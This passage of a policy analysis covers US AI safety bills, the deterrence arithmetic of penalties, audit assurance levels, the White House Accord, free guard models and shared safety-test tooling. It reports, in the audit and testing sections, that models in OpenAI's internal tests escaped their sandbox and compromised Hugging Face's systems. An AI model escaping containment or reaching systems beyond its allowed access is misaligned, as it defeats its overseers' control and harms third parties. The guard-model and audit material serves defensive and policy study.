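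This bill is also the only one of these proposals that could equalize the developers' pace. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much computing and other resources go into developing them. In Gan's model, a common limit of this kind removes the reward for speed, which equal safety spending leaves in place. The bill doesn't set the limits itself, so its effect would depend on how strict CAISI made them.

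The bill's main weakness is that, apart from the power to issue emergency orders, which would take effect almost immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In Gan's main scenario, unregulated developers finish the whole race in that time.

| Proposal | Common safety level | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Not directly, though the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards | Overrides laws on developing models, for three years |
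| FRONTIER Act (July) | Only if the Commerce Department uses its power over frameworks | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | No | Overrides much the same laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No | Leaves them in force |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through approval before release | Leaves them in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, through government standards and tests | Leaves them in force |

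### One floor or many

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later preemption proposals are narrower, but the dispute over them has been at least as fierce as the dispute over safety levels.

The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presented this as turning the California, New York and Illinois laws into national standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something*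 (2026) that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

The July bill is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting, where these concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a lawyer could argue that the word "new" spares laws already passed. The bill's wording might still let a state set a safety level for models, but the state could not make developers publish their results or hire an auditor to prove that they met it, so the rule would be very hard to enforce.

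Several minimum standards need not put A at a disadvantage to B. If both sell in every state, both must meet every state's rules, so their costs stay equal. The rules would mainly add duplicate paperwork. If ten states each required filings that cost $2 million a year, the total would be $20 million, or 0.1% of A's revenue and 5% of C's. But C would avoid most of this cost if the states all used a revenue threshold of $500 million. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so the complaint that state laws burden small companies applies more strongly to it than to SB 53.

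The level of the federal minimum matters far more. Suppose one large state required the full safety programme and Congress then required only a yearly report. If the federal law overrode the state's, B could drop its $500 million programme and A's disadvantage would return. If Congress required the full programme too, the override would not weaken the requirements at first, but no state could strengthen them when new dangers appeared.

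So far, the override would mostly replace state disclosure rules with federal ones, and the July bill is stricter than California's rules in some respects. But it would also block stronger laws that states have yet to pass, which is why it is so important that a federal rule can be updated. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, told Hashim that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system that can change. Anthropic's draft doesn't create one, and it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the leak, the company's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

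There is still a reasonable case for a single minimum standard. A developer can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest large state would in effect set the rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. States could also impose conflicting requirements. Congress could partly address these concerns by letting states set higher safety levels but requiring them to accept one federal report and one audit format. This would reduce developers' paperwork and still let states respond if the federal level proved too low.

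The sponsors of the three newest proposals chose to let states go further. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats behind the SAFE AI Act, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican colleague Celeste Maloy said the act leaves room for her state, Utah, to set its own safeguards.

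## Auditing and enforcing the standard

A law that requires the full safety programme removes A's $500 million disadvantage only if B obeys it. If B ignores the law and nobody notices, A is worse off than before. It still spends $500 million more than B, but must also file proof of compliance and can no longer cut its safety spending when B pulls ahead. If the law sets the floor at $700 million, A's disadvantage grows by $200 million. A may also lose customers who paid extra for a careful developer, because they will assume that the law has made B careful too.

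### When a penalty deters

A developer that considers only its own finances will obey a rule if

p × F > S,

where F is the penalty, p is the chance of detection and S is what the developer saves by breaking the rule. B saves $500 million a year. If detection is certain, any penalty above $500 million a year deters it. If the chance is one in two, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion, and if it is one in five, $2.5 billion.

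Few penalties come close. The Great American AI Act draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. One continuing violation would therefore cost up to $365 million a year. If this penalty backed a law requiring the full programme, B could break the law, pay the maximum fine every day and still save $135 million a year. Two continuing violations would cost it up to $730 million, so B's incentive to comply would depend heavily on whether a court treated a missing safety programme as one violation or several.

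The state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. Even if a state could collect $3 million for each violation, it would have to prove 167 violations in a year to take back B's savings. These laws mostly require disclosure, which is much cheaper than the full programme, but in the example even a yearly report costs $5 million, more than the highest cap.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows how likely detection must be for each penalty to deter B, which saves $500 million a year, and C, which would save $108 million if the law covered it.

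| Maximum penalty | B pays | Detection needed to deter B | C pays | Detection needed to deter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State cap of $3 million | $3 million | Not even 100% is enough | $3 million | Not even 100% is enough |
| $1 million a day, one violation | $365 million | Not even 100% is enough | $365 million | 30% |
| $1 million a day, two violations | $730 million | 68% | $730 million | 15% |
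| 3% of turnover or €15 million | $600 million | 83% | Under $20 million | Not even 100% is enough |

The daily fine deters the small company far more than the large one, and the turnover fine deters the large company far more. C's safety programme would cost 27% of its revenue, so paying a fine of a few percent would be much cheaper than complying. A regulator could avoid both problems by basing the penalty on what a company saves by not complying. If the regulator catches half of all offenders, a fine of slightly more than twice the savings deters both B and C. C's fine would be about $216 million, more than half of its yearly revenue, and it might be unable to pay.

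The savings can also understate what B gains. In the earlier race for a $100 billion prize, a 10% better model was worth $2.4 billion to B on average. If skipping safety work produced that improvement, B would gain $2.9 billion in all, and none of the fines in the table would deter it, but the power to halt sales might. If B keeps half of its revenue after paying for computing, each month without sales costs it about $830 million. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for federal law to include a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases, along with penalties that do not depend on political whims. But a regulator may hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people use, and B may count on that hesitation.

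### What an auditor has to see

The chance of detection depends largely on how much auditors can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can reach correct conclusions about the model it covers that don't hold for the company as a whole. A developer has many versions of its models, some used only internally, and it can change filters and settings after the auditors leave. The models that compromised Hugging Face's systems were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so an audit of the company's public products would not have covered them.

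Auditors should examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Computing records can reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
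|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
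| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them | Tampered monitoring tools, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, plus unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They call the cost figures very uncertain.

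Audits at the first two levels can expose carelessness, but a developer that sets out to cheat could pass them. Even a short audit would probably reveal that B had no safety programme, so B would do better to build a full one, pass the audit and then quietly screen fewer requests. Suppose screening costs B $350 million a year. Checking only one request in ten would save $315 million, and a fine of $365 million would deter this only if the chance of detection were above 86%. An AAL-2 auditor verifies that the system under examination is the one customers use, which might expose the change, but the much more extensive monitoring at AAL-3 is far more likely to do so.

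Better audits are cheap compared with what B can save. If a $5 million audit raised the chance of detection from 20% to 80%, the penalty needed to protect the full programme would fall from $2.5 billion to $625 million.

Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, too few to audit every leading developer at the highest levels. Auditors also lack generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against, which is another reason for a government to write the standard first.

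Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or expose model files to theft. Auditors can work on company premises with monitored devices, as outside reviewers sometimes do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that no customers use.

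### Private auditors and government evaluators

The draft Great American AI Act relied on government-licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations, which would have audited large developers twice a year. CAISI, the testing office in the Commerce Department, would have received $100 million a year to set standards and oversee the auditors. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that no agency could have vetoed a release.

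The draft also shielded these auditors from liability. This protection makes it easier to attract firms to auditing, since one missed danger could otherwise bankrupt them, but it gives them less reason to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created one for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

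ARI argues that the government should carry out the audits itself at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and gradually hand the work over to private auditors it has approved. Brundage and colleagues prefer to build up private auditors now, since governments may lack the expertise and speed to do everything. But some governments already have more staff than the private groups. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees. CAISI has far fewer resources than the UK institute.

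The SAFE AI Act draft would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank examiners work on site at the largest banks. Evaluators who are present every day can examine a model before staff start using it, whereas an auditor who visits twice a year may arrive after it has caused harm. Government evaluators also work for a single employer, which can hold A and B to the same standard. Competing private auditors may apply different standards, and B will look for the most lenient auditor.

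However, resident evaluators depend on their host companies for information, and some will hope for a much better-paid job there. Agencies can reduce the risk of bias by moving evaluators between companies and making them wait before taking a job at one.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies and charities pay for most independent AI assessment today. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this reason, because the auditor still wants next year's contract. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as the most that can safely come from one client. An auditor whose only clients are A, B and C could not stay below that limit.

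The alternatives include an industry levy, public money, and payment by insurers, which need accurate estimates of risk. The table compares three arrangements, assuming each developer's audit costs $5 million a year.

| Who pays | A and B each | C | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, for its own audit | $5 million (0.025% of revenue) | $5 million (1.25%) | The auditor wants to keep the client |
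| All developers, through a levy on revenue | $7.4 million (0.037%) | $0.15 million (0.037%) | Large developers may influence whoever runs the levy |
| The state | Nothing | Nothing | Budget cuts and political pressure |

The levy cuts C's audit bill by 97% and costs A and B only $2.4 million more each. But audits are a small part of the programme, so C's total cost falls only from $108 million to about $103 million. Who pays therefore matters much more for the auditor's independence than for how costs are spread.

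Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. For AAL-3 audits, though, they insist that someone other than the audited company pay.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked by other people. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several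 things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. Auditing AI developers is also harder than measuring emissions from a chimney.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed it with the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Accord sets a common rule for the six companies but includes no penalty for breaking it.

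The one-page document quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for four layers of checks. Each company promises to have controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that makes sure these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

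Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. With no penalty, the deterrence condition fails however good the auditors are. A company that broke its promise would still risk its reputation, and it might face a consumer-protection case if it advertised an audit that never took place. But Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which brings such cases, off his list of agencies that would pursue bad actors.

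At first the Accord had no deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place, and to "aim" for a board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

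The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist, and each company will set its own internal standards. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so the company decides what its controls are supposed to do. A could pass with its $500 million programme and B with a $50 million one, and A would still be at a $450 million disadvantage.

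Supporters make several arguments for starting this way. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The Accord itself says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, as saying that the Accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including new safety methods. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

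The Accord also moved faster than Congress, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its most useful effect may be on auditors, who are in short supply. Six large clients would give them money and experience before any law depends on them. In Gan's model, audits that make safety research more productive lower the risk somewhat, even though developers respond by speeding up.

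Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

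The Accord does little direct harm to A, because it requires so little that a careful developer can comply at almost no extra cost. It could hurt A more by delaying a binding rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed that the pact was only a start. If Congress agrees with Sacks, B can keep saving most of its $500 million.

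## Releasing guard models that every developer can use

Developers can share safety tools without waiting for Congress. In the example, the full safety programme includes $20 million a year for building a guard model to screen requests and answers. If someone else releases a good guard for free, A, B and C no longer need to spend that money. How much this helps depends on how good the free guards are and how much of the cost of screening comes from building the guard rather than running it.

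### How a guard model works

A guard model processes each request before the main model answers it, or each answer before the user sees it, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Many guards also return the category of harm, such as violence or fraud. The developer chooses a cut-off and blocks any text that scores above it.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a simple version. Shieldstral, which the French company released in August 2026, takes a piece of text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. It computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", and the score is

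e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).

If the numbers are 2 and 1, the score is 0.73. The sample code in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* uses a cut-off of 0.5, so it would flag this text. A developer that set the cut-off at 0.8 would let it through.

Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The table gives invented results for one guard at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
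|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 970 | 30 | 49,950 (5%) |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 (1%) |
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 999 (0.1%) |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids blocking about 9,000 harmless requests but lets through 200 more harmful ones. At 0.5, about 92% of the blocked requests are harmless because harmful requests are so rare.

Researchers usually sum up a guard's accuracy with its F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of blocked items that are harmful and R (recall) is the share of harmful items that the guard blocks. At a cut-off of 0.5, the guard in the table would have an F1 score of 94% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but only 15% on the million requests. F1 scores are good for comparing guards on the same test, but a developer can't use them to work out how many customers will have harmless requests blocked.

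### From Llama Guard to adjustable guards

The first widely used filters were proprietary services such as OpenAI's Moderation, according to *ProGuard* (2025). In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a version of its Llama 2 model trained further on examples of harmful and harmless text. Meta has since released several new versions, and other groups have released guards such as WildGuard. These guards learned a fixed list of harms in training, so a developer with different rules had to retrain them.

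Two releases in the autumn of 2025 gave developers more control. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that takes the developer's own written policy along with the text, and reasons through the policy before classifying the text. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with nine fixed categories but three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. It treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. One version checks an answer piece by piece as the main model writes it.

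Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that most of the open guards released in 2026 apply policies that developers write. They include CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi, and Shieldstral, which has only 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and the text version of CoPE-B all have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, even in commercial products.

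### How well the free guards perform

Makers usually publish their own test results, which can overstate how well a guard performs. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest guard on seven sets of English requests, higher than every rival in the comparison. But that average uses the better of the guard's two modes, strict or loose, for each set. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard. A developer that doesn't know in advance which requests it will receive can't switch modes to suit them.

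*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards on requests, on the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and on final answers. The table gives the F1 scores of six of them.

| Guard | Requests | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 40% | 24% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 51% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) | 87% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 88% | 76% | 84% |
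| PolyGuard (8 billion) | 91% | 83% | 84% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 88% | 84% | 86% |

Newer guards are clearly better than the early ones, and size matters less than one might expect. YuFeng-XGuard's narrow lead calls for some caution, because some of TRACE's requests come from a collection called S-Eval, and several people worked on both S-Eval and YuFeng-XGuard.

Even the best guards make many mistakes on this test. PolyGuard misses 9.6% of the harmful requests and blocks 9.1% of the harmless ones. Error rates this high would ruin a commercial service, but they probably wouldn't occur with ordinary customers. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard on five collections of ordinary, harmless material, and both blocked less than 1% of it. The errors seem to be concentrated in borderline cases.

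A guard that raises few false alarms may also miss many attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests but stopped 54% of a set of real attacks. OpenAI's Moderation service did worse on both measures, blocking 2.2% of harmless requests and stopping 49% of attacks. A developer can reduce one kind of error by moving the guard's cut-off for blocking, but this increases the other kind, and reducing both requires a better guard.

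Independent comparisons are still scarce. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia say in *BELLS-O* that existing tests often favour a vendor and leave out cost and delay, so they built their own test of 28 systems. In an earlier comparison, CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, specialized monitoring products performed poorly, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4 did significantly better when asked to judge the same requests. A large developer may therefore get better screening from its own main model than from any free guard, though at a much higher cost per request.

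### Why companies give guards away

Many of these guards reach developers through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an American charity. ROOST started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. It runs a "model community" that offers guards with documentation and advice. It also shares "policy packs", ready-made rules for a particular harm, because small companies seldom have well-tested policies of their own, as ROOST (2026) explains. OpenAI has contributed a set on teen safety.

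A company that needs a guard model for its own use loses little by releasing it. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own training data and to moderate its product Vibe, so it had already paid for the work. Outsiders may now find faults in the model and improve it. Mistral's announcement also promotes Forge, its platform for building custom models. Zentropi gives away the text version of CoPE-B but reserves the version that handles images for subscribers.

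Companies also withhold some of their safety policies and tools. OpenAI says that its published teen safety policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI made a new classifier for child sexual abuse material available for free, but only to organizations that apply and are approved. Applicants must be able to review what the classifier flags and report it to the authorities' clearing house. Anthropic describes its strongest guards in detail but has not released them. Withholding a guard makes it harder for attackers to study, so it may be prudent as well as commercially convenient.

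A law that requires screening would put A at a disadvantage if it published its guard. Without the law, B doesn't screen at all, so it gains no advantage over A from the published guard. If the law made B screen, using A's guard would save B $20 million, while A would save nothing because it had already paid for the guard. A charity or a government could supply the guard without putting any developer at this disadvantage.

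### What a free guard leaves to pay

A free guard model spares developers most of the cost of collecting data and training their own. To train Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team assembled more than 1.19 million examples, which it labelled using both people and other models. The guard model also comes with a list of harms, which saves effort for developers that agree with it. Qwen3Guard's list includes copyright violation and false information about governments, which many developers wouldn't want to block.

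| Cost | Does a free guard remove it? |
|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling examples | Mostly |
| Training the guard | Yes |
| Deciding what counts as harmful | Partly |
| Adapting the guard and testing it | No |
| Computing for every check | No |
| Delay before the user gets an answer | No |
| Business lost through wrongly blocked requests | No |

Adjustable guards move some of the work from training to writing rules. ROOST's tests found that Shieldstral works better with detailed policies than with short ones. A guard can also do well on a public test because the test's definition of harm resembles the guard's training examples, then fail when a developer's policy differs. Results also vary between tests. In Mistral's own comparison, Shieldstral leads five other guards on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, but scores 70% on one multilingual test, against 86% for Nvidia's guard.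 Each developer therefore has to test the guard on its own rules and in its own languages.

The cost of each check depends mainly on the guard's size and how much text it generates. Shieldstral produces a single word, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) point out in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that guards that generate text can take seconds per check, which is too slow for live chat. OpenAI reduces the delay by using small, fast classifiers to select the text that needs the slower check. It also sometimes runs the slower check while the user is already reading the answer.

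### What strong screening costs to run

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. Anthropic has published more detail about its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. It also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

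*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the overhead of screening. Anthropic first introduced a guard that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. This increased the overhead by about half, which would bring it to roughly 36%. Anthropic then put a smaller guard in front, which checks everything and passes only about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4, to about 7%.

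The last step was to replace the small guard with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% and a refusal rate on harmless requests of 0.05%, or 500 per million, measured over a month of real use.

Other developers can copy this design, but they can't simply download the probe, because it works on the internal numbers of one particular model. B would have to train its own. Free guards see only text, so they can serve many different main models but have to do all their computing from scratch. Small guards are improving, however. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a guard with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 90.9 on seven sets of requests, better than every other open guard in its comparison except the larger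 version of the same guard.

A cheaper way of screening is worth far more to a large developer than a free guard. Suppose, as in the discussion of audits, that screening makes up $350 million of B's $400 million in running costs, and that A spends the same. If a new design cut this cost in the same proportion as Anthropic cut its overhead, from 23.7% to 1%, A would pay about $15 million and save $335 million a year. If B did nothing, A's disadvantage would fall from $500 million to $165 million. C, whose screening would cost $7 million at the same share of revenue, would save less than $7 million. This estimate is optimistic because Anthropic's figures cover only one group of dangers, and a full programme has to screen for many others.

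### Who gains in the example

The table assumes that a law requires the full programme and that a charity supplies a guard model as good as the one each developer would have built.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without the free guard | $500 million | $500 million | $108 million |
| Cost with the free guard | $480 million | $480 million | $88 million |
| Share of the bill saved | 4% | 4% | 19% |
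| Burden without the free guard | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27% |
| Burden with the free guard | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22% |

C gets most of the gain, but its burden is still about nine times A's. If C spends $3 million a year adapting and testing the guard, it saves $17 million instead of $20 million. Free tests could save C more, because it spends $40 million building them.

Without the law, the free guard barely reduces the competitive penalty. A would spend $480 million and B nothing, so A's disadvantage would shrink by only 4%. B doesn't screen mainly because it wants to avoid the computing, the delay and the lost customers, and a free guard removes none of these. A free guard does help a developer that wants to screen but can't afford to start. It also makes a law easier to defend, because small companies can't object that they would have to build a guard from scratch.

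### When everyone uses the same guard

A determined attacker can defeat any current guard, and if many developers use the same one, a single weakness may expose them all. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a guard that misses 10% of harmful requests. A harmful request has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three guards if they fail independently, but a 10% chance if the developers use the same guard with the same cut-off.

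An attacker who needs only one answer can try each developer in turn. If each guard misses 10% of harmful requests, a request gets past at least one of three independent guards 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a shared guard. Sharing makes it harder to find a developer that will answer, but each success does more damage because it works against every developer using the guard. The maker of a shared guard can fix a fault for every developer that installs the new version.

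Guards with different names may still share weaknesses. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that Aegis-Guard started from Llama Guard, so it may have inherited some of the same faults. Many teams also train on the same public data. In TRACE, 14 of the 18 guards did best on requests and worst on written reasoning, which suggests a common gap in what they learned. *ProGuard* describes another gap in guards that handle both text and images, because their categories and data still lean towards text.

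Developers can reduce this risk by combining guards that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate guard together did better than either alone, because each caught what the other missed. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. A developer that adds a second free guard from the same family may pay for twice the computing and gain very little.

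A guard also protects only the service that runs it. If C publishes its model's weights, anyone who downloads the model can leave the guard out, because the guard is a separate program. C's free guard would still screen customers on C's own website, but people who want harmful answers could easily avoid it by downloading the model.

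## Releasing evaluation frameworks and benchmarks as a subsidy for safety testing

Building tests for dangerous abilities costs each developer in the example $40 million a year, twice as much as building a guard model. Governments, charities and AI companies already give away software for running tests, along with hundreds of finished tests. Each developer's savings depend on which parts of the work the free software and tests cover.

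### A safety test from start to finish

Suppose C wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network on its own. Its staff first have to define what counts as dangerous, and they decide that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete a quarter of a set of realistic break-ins. Security experts then write 50 break-in tasks and check that each one has a solution. For each task, engineers build a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of a network where the model can run programs without reaching real machines. The sandbox has to be secure, since the models that compromised Hugging Face's systems had escaped from OpenAI's own tests.

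Next, C has to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. The model might complete 6 of the 50 tasks with a plain instruction, but 15 with better instructions, hacking tools and more time. If C stopped at the first result, 12%, it would wrongly conclude that the model was well below the limit.

C then has to score and interpret the results. Fifteen tasks out of 50 is 30%, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be above or below 25%. C can narrow the margin by repeating the tasks or writing more. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a rule for choosing the number of repeats, which is to repeat each task until the random variation within tasks, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variation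 between tasks.

Suppose C finds a variance of 0.10 within tasks and 0.11 between them. Running all 50 tasks ten times only narrows the margin of error to just under 10 points, and further repeats barely help. Running 500 different tasks once each takes about the same amount of computing and narrows it to 4 points. A large set of good tasks is therefore very valuable, and a small company can't easily write one alone.

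| Step | What free tools supply | What C still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | Published lists of hazards | Decide which hazards matter and what result requires safeguards |
| Write test items | Hundreds of finished tests | Write items for dangers and languages that these tests miss |
| Build the environment | Software for sandboxes | Provide computers and security, and connect its own model |
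| Draw out the best performance | Standard tools and agents | Most of the work |
| Score | Automatic scoring and detailed logs | Check a sample by hand |
| Interpret | Other models' scores | Decide whether to release the model |

Elicitation is the biggest gap. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain the largest shared collection of tests, run models without any special elicitation. This is reasonable because the best technique differs from model to model and trying every technique would be impractical. But a developer that runs the tests as supplied will probably underestimate what its model can do.

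### Inspect and its shared collection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its software for running and scoring tests, in May 2024. Its MIT licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. A tester supplies the tasks and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs a model through them. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Inspect*, lists ready-made tools for the model to use, such as a web browser and a command line, and a sandboxing system for running the model's programs. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists add-ons from other groups, including Docent, which summarizes and searches the records of what an AI agent did.

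Several expert organizations prefer Inspect to software of their own. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on top of Inspect. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests of AI agents for scientific research, also uses Inspect because it works with many companies' models and keeps useful logs.

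A companion project, Inspect Evals, holds the finished tests. It grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 200 by June 2026, covering subjects such as hacking, general knowledge and resistance to misuse. AISI runs it with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organization that manages the work. AISI pays for development and maintenance, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy has paid for volunteer coordination.

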